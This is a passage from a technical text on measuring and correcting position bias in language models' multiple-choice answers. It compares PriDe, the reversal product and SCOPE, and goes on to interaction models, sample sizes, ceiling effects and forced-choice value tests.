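With α = 5%, this is 1.15 calls per question for four options and 1.45 for ten. MMLU would take about 16,150 calls, compared with 56,168 for a rotation set. The accuracy of the prior depends on the number of questions used to estimate it, not on their share of the benchmark, so a small benchmark needs a larger α. Five per cent of MMLU is about 700 questions, but 5% of GPQA-Diamond is only ten.

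### How much PriDe improves a score

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models. On ARC-Challenge with α = 5%, PriDe lowered the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters by 5.6 points on average, compared with 8.6 for averaging probabilities over a rotation set. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points with PriDe and 5.7 with the rotation set. PriDe therefore achieves much of the rotation set's reduction in bias with little extra computation, but little of its gain in accuracy.

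The gain in accuracy is small partly because many of PriDe's changes cancel out or don't affect the score. On MMLU, it changed 11.8% of llama-30B's answers. Of these changes, 31% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 25% did the reverse, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.0%. About 0.2 points of that gain came from the estimation questions, which used four calls each. An evaluator who wants every question scored the same way can instead apply the correction to a single ordering of the estimation questions too.

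A balanced key is still necessary, because PriDe only reduces the error from an uneven key. PriDe adds the chance to recover answers that the model would have got right without the bias.

### When the assumptions fail

PriDe applies one prior to all questions, although the bias may vary between them. In the example above, suppose the model has no bias toward any letter on the new question. Its 0.40 for A is then based on the content of the options, and the correction wrongly changes its answer to B. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the priors from the second step. If the prior for A is 0.40 on average but ranges from 0.20 to 0.60, many corrections will be too strong or too weak.

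The correction can increase the bias when there is little to remove, because errors in the correction can outweigh the benefit. Of the 20 models, Llama-2-70B had the smallest standard deviation across letters on MMLU, at 4.1 points, and PriDe raised it to 5.7.

Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between MMLU's subject areas and ARC, but that accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend estimating the prior again when the type of question changes. Within one benchmark, the priors were stable whether they were estimated from 2% or 20% of the questions.

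The derivation also assumes that a model's preference for an option's content does not depend on the order of the other options. Arrangement effects violate this assumption, and they can end up in the estimated prior because rotation keeps most neighbouring options together.

Finally, PriDe needs the model's probabilities. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which did not provide them, Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers to each prompt and used the frequencies. With α = 5%, this takes an average of 115 answers per four-option question, while a plain rotation set takes four. A label that never appears among the 100 answers also has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. The evaluator therefore has to add a small constant, and the prior then depends partly on the constant chosen.

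### The reversal product

Wei and colleagues, who compared the effects of labels and order, also proposed a correction that doesn't require estimating a prior. The evaluator asks each question in one ordering and in its reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each answer text, and chooses the answer with the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the *reversal product*. It takes two calls per question and also requires the model's answer probabilities.

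Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. With four options, a content at A in one ordering is at D in the other, so it receives the model's preferences for A and D together. A content at B or C receives the preferences for B and C. The table shows what happens to four kinds of preference, written as amounts added to an option's log-probability before rescaling:

| Preference | A | B | C | D | A + D | B + C |
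|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters over inner | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A over all others | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The steady drift cancels because every content receives the same total. The preference for outer letters survives in full, because the product counts both the preference and the content's contribution twice. Part of a preference for A alone also survives, as a preference for the outer letters.

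Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shape to the stored scores of open models on MMLU. Adding a drifting or alternating preference did not change any of the reversal product's answers, but a preference for the outer letters, A and D, remained almost entirely. PriDe removed most of each preference after they re-estimated its prior. Evaluators who find a strong preference for both A and D should therefore not rely on reversal.

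### PriDe and the reversal product compared

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared both methods on 41 open models, using benchmarks with four or ten options. They estimated the priors on 5% of the questions and measured the results on the rest, over all rotations. They also tested a simpler prior, the plain average of each label's probability, adapted from batch calibration.

The first two columns of results show the typical relative change in the flip rate (the share of questions whose chosen content changes) and in the positional skew (how unevenly those questions' answers are spread across the letters). Rank reversals are pairs of models whose order on a benchmark changes between rotations.

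| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Placement range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Always the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Average label probability | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
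| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the placement range by similar amounts, but only the product makes answers much more stable. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, compared with 15.9% and 0.9% with the product. PriDe mainly changes which letters the unstable answers fall on, so a study that reported only the placement range would miss most of the difference between the two methods.

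Some of the product's advantage probably comes from combining two calls for every answer, whereas PriDe corrects a single one.

About 39% of the questions that stopped flipping under the product settled on a wrong option, which explains the 6.2-point rise in the last column. The harm is smaller than this suggests, because the model had already answered about two in five of these wrongly in every rotation, but with different wrong options. In nine out of ten cases, the answer settled on the option the model already chose most often. The product mostly makes the model choose that option consistently, whether or not it is correct.

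Using PriDe before the reversal product narrows the placement range more than either method alone. The combination takes little more compute than the product alone, so it is sensible when probabilities are available and the budget allows two calls per question.

### SCOPE: moving the correct answers away from the bias

PriDe and the reversal product correct the model's answers, whereas *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) changes the test. It first measures the model's position bias with 1,000 *null prompts*, in which the model must pick one of several options made of random letters, and calculates how often the model chose each position. It then places the correct answers to the real questions mostly in the positions the model rarely chose.

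If p_i is the share of null prompts on which the model chose position i, the probability of placing a correct option there is proportional to 1/p_i. For example:

| Position | Model's choices on null prompts | Placement of correct options |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 12% |
| Second | 30% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 24% |
| Fourth | 10% | 48% |

SCOPE also replaces the labels with identical dashes and tends to place the wrong option most similar in meaning to the correct one far from it.

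The aim is to equalise the *lucky rate*, the probability that a model which ignores the contents would still be right. In the example, it is 0.40 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.48, or 19.2%. Jeong and colleagues state as a theorem that the lucky rate with n options is 1/n, but their proof shows only that it is at most 1/n, with equality only for a model without bias. An ordinary balanced key gives a lucky rate of exactly 1/n whatever the model's bias. With a quarter of the correct options in each position, the rate in the example is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 4, or 25%.

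SCOPE therefore gives each model a different key and a different score for guessing. The reported lucky rates on four-option questions range from 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A rate of 0.4% is possible only if the model chose some position on at most 0.4% of the null prompts, or about four in 1,000. In that case, the placement of the correct options depends heavily on a few answers.

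Placing correct options in disfavoured positions also lowers a biased model's score on questions where it isn't guessing. The earlier two-option model prefers the correct content by 2:1 but triples the odds of whatever comes first, so it is right only when the correct option is first, and it scores 50% on a balanced test. On null prompts it would choose the first position 75% of the time. SCOPE would therefore put only 25% of the correct options there, and the bias would still affect the score, lowering it to 25%.

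Moving the similar wrong option also affects models differently. In a preliminary test on MMLU, separating it from the correct option made Claude 3 Haiku choose it less often but barely changed the model's accuracy. The same change made Llama 3 8B choose it more often, and that model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 64.2%.

The main evidence for SCOPE is that answers became more consistent. When Jeong and colleagues asked 500 MMLU questions five times each, GPT-4o mini was right all five times on 312 questions with the original test and 372 with SCOPE. The number it got wrong all five times also rose, from 59 to 105, while the number it got right at least three times rose only from 368 to 381. But all five repeats used the same ordering, so the comparison measures randomness in the answers rather than sensitivity to order, and a model that always chose the first option would be perfectly consistent.

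PriDe did badly in the same comparison. With it, GPT-4o mini answered only 162 questions correctly all five times. This may not have been a fair test, because Jeong and colleagues budgeted 5% extra calls for PriDe, but fully rotating 5% of the four-option questions takes 15% extra calls, not counting any sampling to estimate probabilities.

Null prompts can be a low-compute way to look for a position preference in a model that returns only text. The results may not apply to real questions, because position bias varies with the prompt. A balanced key is safer for comparing models because it gives every model the same test.

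### Worst-case orderings

None of these corrections guarantees that a model will answer a particular question correctly in every order. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, searched for an ordering that made the model fail and counted a question as right only if they found none. For MMLU, this amounts to the strict rule over all 24 orderings. They tested models from 2023, with and without PriDe:

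| Model | Original order | Original order, PriDe | Worst case | Worst case, PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.9% | 42.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.2% | 52.4% | 18.3% | 19.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.6% | 49.4% | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.7% | 55.3% | 26.3% | 27.7% |

PriDe barely raised the worst-case scores. Zong and colleagues explain that it applies a single correction for each letter, while the bias toward each letter changes with the question and the order of the options. They also tried estimating the bias from empty options such as "N/A", much as SCOPE does with null prompts, but this made no meaningful difference to the worst-case scores either.

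The worst-case scores look worse than they are because Zong and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 25%, whereas a model that guessed afresh in each ordering would almost never get all 24 right. PriDe was also designed to reduce a model's average preference for certain letters, and this test is far stricter than that. Still, the result agrees with the unchanged flip rate in the 2026 comparison. An evaluator who needs to know which questions a model answers reliably has to ask the questions in more orderings.

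Retraining or redesigning a model to ignore option order can help, but the resulting score does not describe the original model.

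## Estimating how position bias depends on content

PriDe corrects every question for the same letter preference, so it works well only if one preference describes them all. Position bias can differ from question to question, and an analyst who uses a balanced set of orderings will still miss this unless they check for it. These differences are interactions. There are three kinds, and each requires different data to estimate.

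Position can interact with one question's own contents. On the radiator question, being listed first might help "light" more than it helps "electrical".

Position bias can also interact with a feature that many questions or options share, such as subject, length, difficulty or moral charge. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) compared two random orders of the options in models that pick an option directly, without writing text. The models chose the same answer in both orders on at least 95.6% of questions with unordered categories, but on only 58.1% to 78.0% of questions whose options formed a scale. Randomising the order changed overall accuracy by less than one point, so this difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

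Finally, position can interact with an experimental condition. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined whether language models prefer text written by language models, and their own text in particular. Each model chose between a human text and a model-written one, in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the pairs that contained its own product descriptions, but on only 26% of the pairs with other models' descriptions. A pair decided by position counts as one win and one loss, which pulls the result towards 50%. Llama therefore seemed to favour its own descriptions 19.5 points less than those of other models. Among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own 1.9 points more. The second figure is only a rough correction, because it compares two differently selected groups of pairs, but it shows that balancing the order doesn't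 prevent position bias from distorting a comparison between conditions.

### What each set of orderings can show

We can learn little about a single question's contents from one set of rotations, as Phi-3-mini's probabilities on the radiator question show. With "electrical" first and "heat" second, the odds were 1.3 to 1 in favour of "electrical". With "light" first and "heat" last, they were 2.1 to 1 in favour of "light". "Light" may be the better distractor, first place may help it more than it helps "electrical", or last place may hurt "heat" more than second place does. The four rotations put each content in each position only once, so they can't show which explanation is right.

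After allowing for general differences between the four contents and between the four positions, an analyst still has 3 × 3 = 9 independent interactions to estimate, which describe how the position effect differs between contents. The probabilities in one prompt add up to 1, so each prompt gives only three independent comparisons, and four prompts give 12. Estimating the general differences uses three comparisons for the contents and three for the positions, which leaves only six for the nine interactions.

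Some interactions therefore cannot be detected. Suppose each content gains 0.5 in log-score only in the position it has in ordering 1. All four options then gain equally in that prompt, so its probabilities stay the same. The detectable interactions are mixed with arrangement effects, because a rotation set shows each content in each position with only one arrangement of the others.

The 12 even permutations, the pair-balanced set for four options, solve most of this problem. Each content appears in each position three times, with different neighbours, and all nine interactions can be estimated equally well. Two of the set's three groups of four orderings are enough, because the interactions that can't be estimated from one group can be estimated from the others.

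| Orderings per question | Times each content appears in each position | Interactions within one question | Interactions with a feature or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 0 or 1 | none | yes |
| Rotation set (4) | 1 | six of nine, mixed with arrangement effects | yes |
| Two groups of the pair-balanced set (8) | 2 | all nine | yes |
| Pair-balanced set (12) | 3 | all nine | yes |
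| Full permutation (24) | 6 | all nine | yes |

Even full permutation cannot separate any effect of being read after the other options from the effect of last place itself, because the last of four options always follows the other three.

Every entry in the last column is "yes" because different questions serve as replicates. To test whether position bias is stronger in law than in mathematics, an evaluator needs to present each question only once. If the correct option's position is randomized within each subject, questions with the correct option first are otherwise no different, on average, from those with it last. The evaluator can then compare the accuracy gap between the two positions in law with the gap in mathematics. However, subject is not randomized, so if law questions also have longer options, a difference between the gaps may be due to length. Comparing experimental conditions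 is safer in this respect because the evaluator can use the same questions in the same orderings under both conditions.

### A choice model with a position term for each question

The three interactions fit into one model. For content i at position r of question q,

log score = c_qi + b_r + d_r · x_q + u_qr

The probability of choosing an option is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the options. The term c_qi is the appeal of the option's content, and b_r is the general effect of position r. The feature x_q might be 1 for law questions and 0 for others, in which case d_r is the extra effect of position r in law. An experimental condition enters the formula in the same way, and a feature of individual options, such as length, is written x_qi. The last term, u_qr, is the part of the position effect that is specific to the question.

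For example, if b is 0.3 for the first position and d is 0.2, being listed first multiplies an option's score by 1.65 in law and by 1.35 in other subjects.

Fitting is easy when the analyst has access to probabilities and at least one rotation set per question. For each question, the analyst averages the log-probability of the option in first position across rotations and subtracts the same average for the option in last position. Within a rotation set, every option appears once in each position, so the effects of content cancel, leaving one *position contrast* per question. An ordinary regression of these contrasts on the feature then estimates how the first-to-last difference changes with the feature. Each question contributes one row, so repeated calls are not counted as independent evidence.

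If only the chosen answers are available, the analyst can fit a logit model in which the position effects vary randomly between questions. It is simpler to leave out u_qr and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) likewise bases the interval for its legal data on the 400 questions rather than the 1,600 answers to them.

When a feature varies only between groups, the sample size for testing its effect is the number of groups. A test of whether bias differs between technical and other subjects in MMLU therefore has a sample size of 57, the number of subjects, however many questions each contains. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 groups as the usual minimum. They note that with only 11 to 20 groups, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. This also limits claims about which kinds of model have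 more position bias, because few studies test 50 models.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest published model, fitted to the option probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. In it, each option has its own appeal, which can rise or fall with a language model's ability, and each language model has its own preference for each position. The statistical model also includes a kind of interaction with difficulty, since each language model's answers move towards its own fallback pattern over the positions as questions get harder for it.

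These terms improved predictions only slightly. The full version predicted 70.70% of held-out answers, compared with 70.56% without the position preferences and 70.54% without the fallback.

Fei and colleagues avoid reordering the options because of its cost, so they estimate position preferences from differences between language models. If all 189 models favoured A by the same amount, the fit could attribute nearly all of that preference to A having more appealing contents. Reordering the options in even a small share of the questions would remove the ambiguity. Their statistical model also has no term like u_qr, so it assigns the same position bias to any two equally hard questions.

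### Estimating the variation between questions from two ordering sets

Position contrasts vary between questions even when the bias does not, because randomness and arrangement effects add noise. An evaluator can separate real variation in the bias from this noise without fitting a full model by measuring every question twice with different orderings.

1. Ask each question in two position-balanced sets that share no ordering, such as the first two groups of the pair-balanced set.
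2. Calculate the position contrast for each question in each set.
3. Calculate the covariance of the two contrasts across questions.

Let t_q be the question's own deviation from the average contrast, and let e and e′ be the errors in the two sets. If the errors are unrelated to t_q and to each other,

variance within one set = τ² + error variance

covariance between the sets = τ²

where τ² is the variance of t_q. Only the part that a question carries from one set to the other contributes to the covariance.

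Suppose the contrasts have a variance of 0.50 in each set and a covariance of 0.30 between the sets. Then τ is √0.30, or about 0.55, and the remaining 0.20 of the variance is noise. Taking the square root of the full variance would give 0.71, which overstates how much the bias differs between questions.

An evaluator can use τ to judge whether one correction suits all questions. If the contrasts are normally distributed, with an average of 0.40 in favour of first place and a τ of 0.55, the model favours last place on about 23% of questions. Correcting for a first-place preference would increase the bias on those questions.

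With 300 questions (2,400 calls), the 95% interval for this covariance runs from about 0.23 to 0.37, which gives an interval for τ of about 0.48 to 0.61. The analyst can estimate a feature's contribution from the same data. For example, if subtracting each subject's average contrast lowers the covariance from 0.30 to 0.24, subject accounts for a fifth of the variation between questions.

The method attributes any effect that both sets share to the question. Suppose "electrical" makes the model less likely to choose whichever option follows it. If "electrical" comes before "heat" equally often in both sets, some of this effect of the arrangement is counted in τ². Randomness in the model's answers doesn't cause this problem, provided each set uses separate model calls and no cache returns stored answers.

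### Why interactions need larger samples

Comparing the position bias in two halves of a test takes four times as many questions as estimating the overall bias with the same standard error. If position contrasts have variance V, their average over n questions has variance V/n. Each half has only n/2 questions, so its average has variance 2V/n, and the difference between the halves has variance 4V/n. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the overall average, and reducing it to the same size takes 4n questions.

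Interactions are usually smaller than the main effect. Detecting one that is half as large requires halving the standard error, which brings the total to 16 times as many questions as the main effect needs. In the earlier example, where reordering changed the result on 10% of questions, detecting a position gap of 2 points took 1,950 questions. Detecting a 2-point difference between the position gaps in two halves of the test would take about 7,800. A 1-point difference would take about 31,000, more than twice as many as MMLU has.

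Uneven groups increase the variance. If a share f of the questions has the feature, the variance is V/(n · f(1 − f)). This is about 11 times V/n when f is 10%, compared with four times V/n when the groups are equal.

Conditions are easier to compare because both can use the same questions. If a question's contrasts under the two conditions each have variance V and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2V(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 this equals V, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs no more questions than the main effect, although each question takes twice as many calls.

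These numbers are a reason to choose one or two features before seeing the results. An analyst who tests 20 features at the 5% level should expect about one false discovery.

### The same bias at 50% and at 95%

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Suppose that moving the correct option to a favoured position adds 0.5 to its log-odds on every question, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. The table shows the effect on accuracy, assuming all questions in a group are equally hard. The last column gives the number of questions per position needed to detect the gap, using separate questions and the same standards as before.

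| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap | Questions per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 250 |
| 70% | 79.4% | 9.4 points | 330 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 points | 860 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points | 1,670 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points | 8,200 |

When position bias is measured by accuracy, it is larger for hard questions than for easy ones, because position can change the total score by more points when questions are hard. This does not mean that the model's preference for the position is stronger on hard questions.

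The bias can legitimately be measured on the accuracy scale, to see how much it affects a score, or on the log-odds scale, to see whether the bias itself has changed. A difference that has the same direction on both scales is more convincing than one that appears on only one.

Converting a group's accuracy to log-odds does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that, without bias, the log-odds of a correct answer are +2 for half the questions in a group and −2 for the other half, and that they are 1 higher when the correct option is in the favoured position than when it is in the other. The group's accuracy is then 55.3% in the favoured position and 44.7% in the other, a difference of only 0.43 in log-odds. Groups with a wider mix of difficulties therefore appear to have less bias. The position contrast avoids this by using probabilities for each question.

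### Ceiling effects

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran into this problem with gpt-4o-mini, claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-2.5-flash and grok-3. Tamba gave the models questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order and the temperature set to zero, and tested for position bias with a chi-squared test. Before half of the data had come in, Tamba published a cryptographic hash of falsifiable predictions.

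The test detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Within that band, weaker models' accuracy fell steadily from position A to position D, which Tamba attributes to processing load. In a narrow range of ability, accuracy dropped only at D, which Tamba attributes to ambiguous content. Every leading model scored above the band on standard MMLU questions, and Tamba concludes that the lack of signal there means bias could not be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

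The conclusion is sound, but the upper limit of 95% accuracy depends on the size of the test. The study made 24,000 calls, with 50 questions in 24 orderings for each model and subject, or 1,200 answers. At 95% accuracy, only 60 of these answers are wrong, and they probably come from a few questions, so adding more orderings of the same questions would barely help. A test with thousands of questions could detect the same bias at accuracies well above 95%.

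The lower limit is harder to explain, because Llama-30B scored only about 53% on MMLU in the answer-moving experiment and its placement range of 27 points was still easy to detect. According to Tamba, the processing-load pattern hides differences between subjects when scores are below 60%. The lower limit may therefore apply more to the interaction between position bias and subject than to position bias itself.

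*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shows that a test provides little information when a model scores close to 100%. On 77 questions from an official US law school admission test, GPT-5 scored 98.7% in the original order and 97.4% in a shuffled order, a difference of one question. On 1,037 further questions, leading models' answers changed between right and wrong 0.5% to 6.2% of the time, and small models' answers 25% to 30% of the time.

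After the options were shuffled, the small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost. Position bias could produce the same result, because a random shuffle moves about as many correct options into a favoured position as out of it. The result therefore doesn't support the study's reading that the models were answering randomly rather than favouring a position. The models also spread their answers evenly over the five letters, which is better evidence for that reading.

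It also tested for equivalence, which is the right way to support a claim of no effect, and showed that reordering changed the scores of GPT-5 and two other models by less than two points. However, when scores are near 100%, even a two-point change can reflect a strong position preference. An increase from 97% to 99% is a change of 1.1 in log-odds, which is enough to move a question from 50% to 75%.

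Position can affect other measures even when it doesn't change accuracy. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compare an original machine learning research proposal with a version that contains a methodological flaw. Even when a model chose the original in both orders, the order often changed its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. When capable models chose the original in only one order, their explanations identified the real flaw more than 86% of the time. In those cases, the models had the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it in the other order.

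When a model answers almost every question correctly, an evaluator can compare log-probabilities or stated confidence, or use harder questions. If accuracy is the only measure, the report should give the interval for the bias in log-odds, which shows how large a bias the test could have missed.

### Position bias under uncertainty

Option order matters most when a model is unsure. In *Maya a1*, reordering the options changed a small model's answer on 54% of the questions in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

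A constant position bias would also produce results like this, because it can reverse a narrow preference but not a wide one. The results therefore do not show that the bias grows with uncertainty. An interaction exists only if the position effect itself changes with uncertainty.

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied uncertainty deliberately. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers. For low uncertainty, the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. For medium uncertainty, they removed the passage, and for high uncertainty, they also replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. They added two sets of English comparisons. In WebGPT, a model picks the better of two answers to a question. In Winning Arguments, it picks the more persuasive of two online comments without seeing the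 post they reply to.

The table shows accuracy when the preferred answer comes first minus accuracy when it comes second, in percentage points. At the high level, neither answer is correct, so the "preferred" one is arbitrary.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
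| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

In Labruna and colleagues' study, position-bias gaps grew with uncertainty, but three levels of uncertainty are too few to establish the exponential growth they report. Part of the growth also comes from measuring the gaps in points rather than log-odds. Gemma's gap tripled from 1.1 to 3.3 points between the low and medium levels, but barely changed in log-odds, from 0.14 to 0.15. Gemini 1.5's gap also rose in log-odds, from 0.29 to 0.72, so the scale alone does not explain its increase, but its bias may not have become stronger. Without the passage, the model probably has weaker preferences between the two answers, so a constant bias can overturn more of them. The figures for the high level are even less reliable, because four of the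 five models gave hundreds or thousands of invalid answers.

The changes of direction are much better evidence of an interaction, because scale can shrink or stretch a bias but can't reverse it. Four of the five models favoured the first answer in WebGPT and the second in Winning Arguments. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument often comes later, as a reply. The two tasks also had different prompts, which could explain the reversal instead.

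*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar but smaller difference for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a given set of options without writing text. In one political science study, Jev favoured the second of two statements by about 0.036 in probability, while in another it showed almost no position bias. Its flip rates in the two studies were 8.8% and 8.5%, so comparing them would not have revealed the interaction. A correction estimated in one study would have been wrong for the other.

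Researchers who use uncertainty as a feature have to measure it separately from the answers under study. The probability a model gives to its top option in a list is a poor measure, because position bias can inflate it. Huang and colleagues instead measured uncertainty from Qwen3-8B's judgements of each option alone, which order cannot affect. From the least to the most certain questions on this measure, flips became far rarer, but the model's average confidence when it saw the whole list rose only from 93% to 99.5%.

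Their results also show that the apparent effect of one feature can partly reflect another. As the number of options rose from two to 20, the share of questions on which the model was uncertain rose from 7% to 24%, and flips became more common. An analyst who tested only the number of options would find an effect that works at least partly through uncertainty.

### Forced-choice tests of values

Tests of a model's values often ask it to choose between two defensible options, with no correct answer. A model may be close to indifferent between them, which is when position most influences its choice.

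Let c be the model's preference for one side in log-odds, and let b be the advantage of standing first. The log-odds of choosing that side are c + b when it is first and c − b when it is second. The table keeps c at 1, a preference of 73%, and varies only b:

| Position effect b | Side chosen when first | Side chosen when second | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
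| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

A strong position effect makes a clear preference look like near-indifference. A persona, language or reasoning mode can therefore change the result by changing only the position effect. For example, if reasoning lowers the position effect b from 3 to 0 and leaves the preference unchanged, the balanced average rises from 55% to 73%, and the model appears to have a stronger preference than before.

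Averaging the log-odds of the two orders recovers c as long as the model gives both answers at least occasionally in each order. If it picks the same letter in all 20 draws of both orders, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on one of the dilemmas that Won and colleagues used, the data contain almost no information about c.

Won and colleagues measured how committed each model was to one side of each dilemma, on an index from 0 (a 50/50 split on every dilemma) to 1 (always the same side). Through a subscription command-line client, Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. Through the API, it scored 0.66 and did so on 39%. The client adds its own system prompt, and a separate experiment showed that a system prompt alone can shift the choices. An auditor who saw only the client's overall score would have judged the model fairly neutral, although it scored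 0.62 through the client on the seven dilemmas where it switched letters to follow the content.

They recommend that every such index be reported with the share of dilemmas where the majority letter is the same in both orders. For an indifferent model, the chance level of this share is about a third with 20 draws per order, and it rises towards 50% with more draws because ties become rarer. Comparing the two shares directly, as in the table above, avoids relying on a chance level that depends on the number of draws.

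The same caution applies to questionnaires. In the Political Compass study, Debevc and colleagues warn that a score near the centre does not prove that a model is centrist, because answering randomly or always choosing the first option also produces an average near the centre. Rankings may be more robust than scores. Didenko and colleagues found that their 20 models kept broadly the same order across roles and topics, even where the scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. The order also held across two languages and two temperatures for the 11 models they tested this way.

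One remedy is to let the model express indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to forced choices between values. The evaluator has to vary the positions of these answers along with the others. If the analysis then drops the neutral answers, as this study does, the results describe only the comparisons in which the model chose a value.

Another precaution is to record the results for each order separately. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) elicits preferences by presenting every pair of items in both orders, with several wordings and repeated draws, and labels the items with two random letters instead of A and B. It then adds up each item's wins over both orders. These totals can't distinguish a model that finds two items equally good from one that always picks the first. Storing each item's wins in each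 order, four counts per pair, takes no extra calls and gives separate estimates of c and b. Each item keeps its letter in both orders, so a preference for one of the letters still counts as a preference for the item. Swapping the letters in half of the draws would remove this letter bias.
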